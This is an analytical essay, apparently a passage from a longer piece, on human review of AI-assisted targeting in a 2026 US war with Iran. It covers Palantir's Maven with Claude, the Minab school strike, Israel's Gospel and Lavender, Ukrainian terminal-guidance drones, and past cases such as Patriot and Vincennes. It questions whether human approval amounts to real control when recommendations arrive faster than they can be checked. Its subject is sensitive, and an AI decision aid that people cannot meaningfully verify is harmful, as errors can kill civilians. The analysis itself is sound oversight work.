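American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about one every four minutes over the 38 days.

Neither number measures how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many people work at once. If 50 teams had shared 1,000 targets evenly over the day, each team would have had 72 minutes per target. Analysts may also have prepared many targets months earlier, which would have given them more time but let the information go out of date. The average would be a limit only if one person had to perform a step for every target. For example, an officer who approved all 1,000 strikes that day without sleeping would have had at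 most 86 seconds for each.

Reviewers' work may have become harder after the first day. A former official told Defense One that forces tend to work through their prepared list of targets early in a war. They must then find new ones while the fighting goes on. A target found and struck within an hour could get less scrutiny than one from the first day, even though the overall pace is slower.

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, was central to this work. It combined intelligence from many sources to identify targets and rank them by priority. Anthropic's Claude added a layer of reasoning to it, and Anduril's Lattice combined sensor data. The output was a recommendation, so a person still had to decide what to do with it.

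Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, said that AI had helped cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Speed clearly helps with some jobs. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said that intelligence on threats now reached aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. A false warning may make a crew turn away unnecessarily, but the crew may die if a true warning arrives half an hour late.

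The benefit of faster recommendations is harder to judge when the result is a strike. Suppose software that used to propose 10 targets an hour, the most one team could check, now proposes 40. The commander can find three more teams, leave 30 targets waiting, or have the same team check each one in a quarter of the time. All three options keep a person in charge of every decision, but the last makes that person much less likely to notice a mistake.

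Officials have described the human role in general terms. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said commanders "remain in charge of every decision", NDTV reported. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said a planned network of AI agents would keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision.

At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not guarantee control over decisions that AI helps to make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning doesn't contradict the Pentagon's June statement, because a commander can make every decision and still be unable to verify the information behind it, as Captain Rogers was.

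To settle the matter, outsiders would need to know how long reviewers spent on each recommendation, what evidence they saw besides the machine's conclusion, and how many recommendations they rejected. They would also need a sample of recommendations that someone had independently checked for correctness, because a low rejection rate can mean either good software or careless reviewers.

### The school in Minab

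A strike on an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base in Minab, Iran, killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. NDTV's June report mentions it but gives no findings, and doesn't say that AI selected or proposed the target.

The use of AI elsewhere in the campaign doesn't show that AI had a part in this strike. A weapon aimed at the base could have missed. Someone could have aimed at the school because an old record listed the building as military, or because software or an analyst had misidentified it. Only evidence from the strike itself can show which of these happened, if any.

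Investigators would need to find out who or what first proposed the target, when someone last checked the information on it, and what the person who approved the strike could see. If AI was involved, they would also need to find out whether it introduced the mistake or passed on one already in the data. A reviewer could check the original source to catch a mistake the AI introduced, but would need a new source to catch one already in the data.

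AI might also prevent some errors of this kind. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope software could compare proposed targets with public websites such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. That would help only if the public map were right and the reviewer had time to look into the warning.

### Israel and Ukraine

For years, Israel has used AI systems such as Gospel and Lavender to combine intelligence and recommend targets, according to The Washington Institute. Like Maven's, their recommendations leave room for a human decision, but a reader can't tell from the word "recommend" how much checking takes place. A person might spend an hour comparing sources or only click "approve."

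In Ukraine, drones with automatic final guidance move the last human decision earlier in the attack. The operator picks a target on the video, and the drone steers itself for the last stretch. This helps when jamming cuts the radio link, but the operator may be unable to call off the attack if a civilian car comes into view. How often the drone hits the chosen target doesn't measure the operator's decision, so a fair test would also measure how well operators choose when the picture is poor and how often the scene changes between their choice and the impact.

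### What operational records leave out

Real operations involve fear, real consequences and an enemy who is trying to win, which no simulator can provide. But accident reports start from cases where people failed to stop a mistake, so they can't show how often people succeed. Patriot crews fired at two friendly aircraft in 2003. Those two shootings would look the same whether the crews had caught half of the software's mistakes, by recognising two other false alarms and holding fire, or 99% of them, by recognising 200.

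Armed forces rarely publish the mistakes that people catch in time. Hawley mentions close calls with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991, but only as anecdotes. The Gettysburg investigation is an exception, because it records that the crew also targeted a third fighter but didn't fire.

Comparisons are just as rare. There is no version of the first day in Iran without Maven to compare against, so Maven's effect on errors is hard to separate from the effects of better weapons, a weaker enemy or more analysts. A comparison with an earlier war would have the same problem. The ship whose crew read the airliner's data correctly in 1988 provides at best a single, unplanned comparison.

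Much of the evidence is also secret or missing. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and its public summary says the data were often insufficient to determine the exact causes of the shootings. Officials removed names, intelligence and most of the rules of engagement from the published report on the Vincennes. There are good reasons for secrecy, since an enemy could exploit a list of the cases that confuse a crew, but it leaves outsiders dependent on what officials choose to release.

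Official accounts can also be wrong about who was at fault. In 2017, the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker and ten sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. Ding argues that boards of inquiry tend to avoid the design of a system, partly because the officers who sit on them don't want to implicate the senior people who bought it. His theory is that bad software development causes accidents, so he is likely to look for it, but the boards' reports do tend to begin with the crew.

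Recordings can correct some of what witnesses misremember. Witnesses from the Vincennes wrongly remembered a descending aircraft, and without the ship's data tapes investigators might have believed them. The tapes also recorded which buttons the operators pressed, but not which numbers anyone looked at, so the reason for the altitude mistake is still disputed.

The Senate's draft defence bill proposes a database of near misses, which could supply some of the cases missing from the record in which crews caught a mistake. It would depend on crews reporting those mistakes, including ones they had nearly made themselves. They are more likely to report them if doing so can't lead to a reprimand.
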